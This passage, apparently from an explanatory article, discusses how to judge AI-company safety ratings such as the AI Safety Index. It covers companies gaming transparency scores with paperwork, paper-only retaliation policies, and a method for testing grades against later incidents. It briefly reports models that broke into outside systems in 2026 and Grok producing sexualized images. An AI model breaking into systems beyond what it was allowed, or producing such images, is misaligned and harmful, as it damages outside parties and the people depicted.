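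Most of that gain had disappeared by 2025. Changes to the index explain some of the fall, but some companies also became more secretive. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024. Five of the largest companies finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

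To separate a rating's effect from other causes, a researcher could compare practices the rating covers with similar ones it doesn't. If companies improved equally on both, a new law or pressure from customers is a more likely cause than the rating. Comparing rated developers with similar unrated ones would also help, although few unrated developers are the same size.

### Better paperwork

EleutherAI predicted in 2023 that companies would raise their transparency scores by hiring people to write documents about every item being scored, whether or not the documents were useful. The 2025 results are consistent with this prediction, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that left the work to the researchers. But companies willing to write a report are probably more open to begin with, so the difference doesn't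 prove that paperwork alone raises scores.

One way to detect a policy that exists only on paper is to compare it with a case it should cover. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta 10 out of 10 for listing and banning forms of retaliation, but zero for making clear that non-disparagement agreements can't block safety complaints. An emergency arbitration ruling has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left. All nine developers scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for having them independently certified, so even the best policies are largely untested.

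Companies may also use good grades in their marketing. One of the Index's reviewers complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The reviewer was talking about safety claims in general, but a company could use first place in the Index the same way. Anyone who sees a grade in a sales pitch should check which edition it comes from and whether it covers the product on sale.

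### Testing a rating against later incidents

A rating could pass all the checks described so far and still be useless for predicting which developers will cause harm. The AI Safety Index's published method has no step for comparing old grades with later incidents.

Individual cases can support a rating or seem to contradict it. In December 2025 the Index gave xAI an F for Current Harms, the lowest score of the eight companies, and within weeks Grok was producing sexualized images on a huge scale. But the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the top four companies in the July table. That pattern is more likely to reflect disclosure bias than a real link between good grades and trouble, and these companies probably also run more cybersecurity tests on more capable models.

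A fair test would start with the July 2026 grades and specify in advance which events over the following year will count. The best events would be ones that companies can't easily hide, such as court findings and the results of outside tests that cover every developer. The grades in each domain also need a suitable outcome to be tested against. Governance grades, for example, should predict retaliation cases, but there is no reason to expect them to predict jailbreaks.

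People who have not seen the grades would then judge how serious each event was and how strong the evidence is, and adjust for exposure where that makes sense. Finally, the researchers would compare the Index's predictions with a simpler forecast, because the grades add nothing as a forecast unless they do better. The simpler forecast could assume that each company will repeat its previous year's record.

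A single edition could confirm only a very strong pattern. If the grades had no predictive value, the top three of the nine companies would have the three lowest incident rates only once in 84 tries. At least two of them would be among the lowest three about 23 percent of the time, so that result would prove little. Combining several editions would help, but most of the same companies appear each time, so the added grades would not be fully independent evidence.

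A rating could also look mistaken because it prompted a company to improve. A company that gets an F, for example, might fix its problems and then have a good year. Researchers would therefore need to record which companies changed their practices after being graded, and analyze those cases separately.
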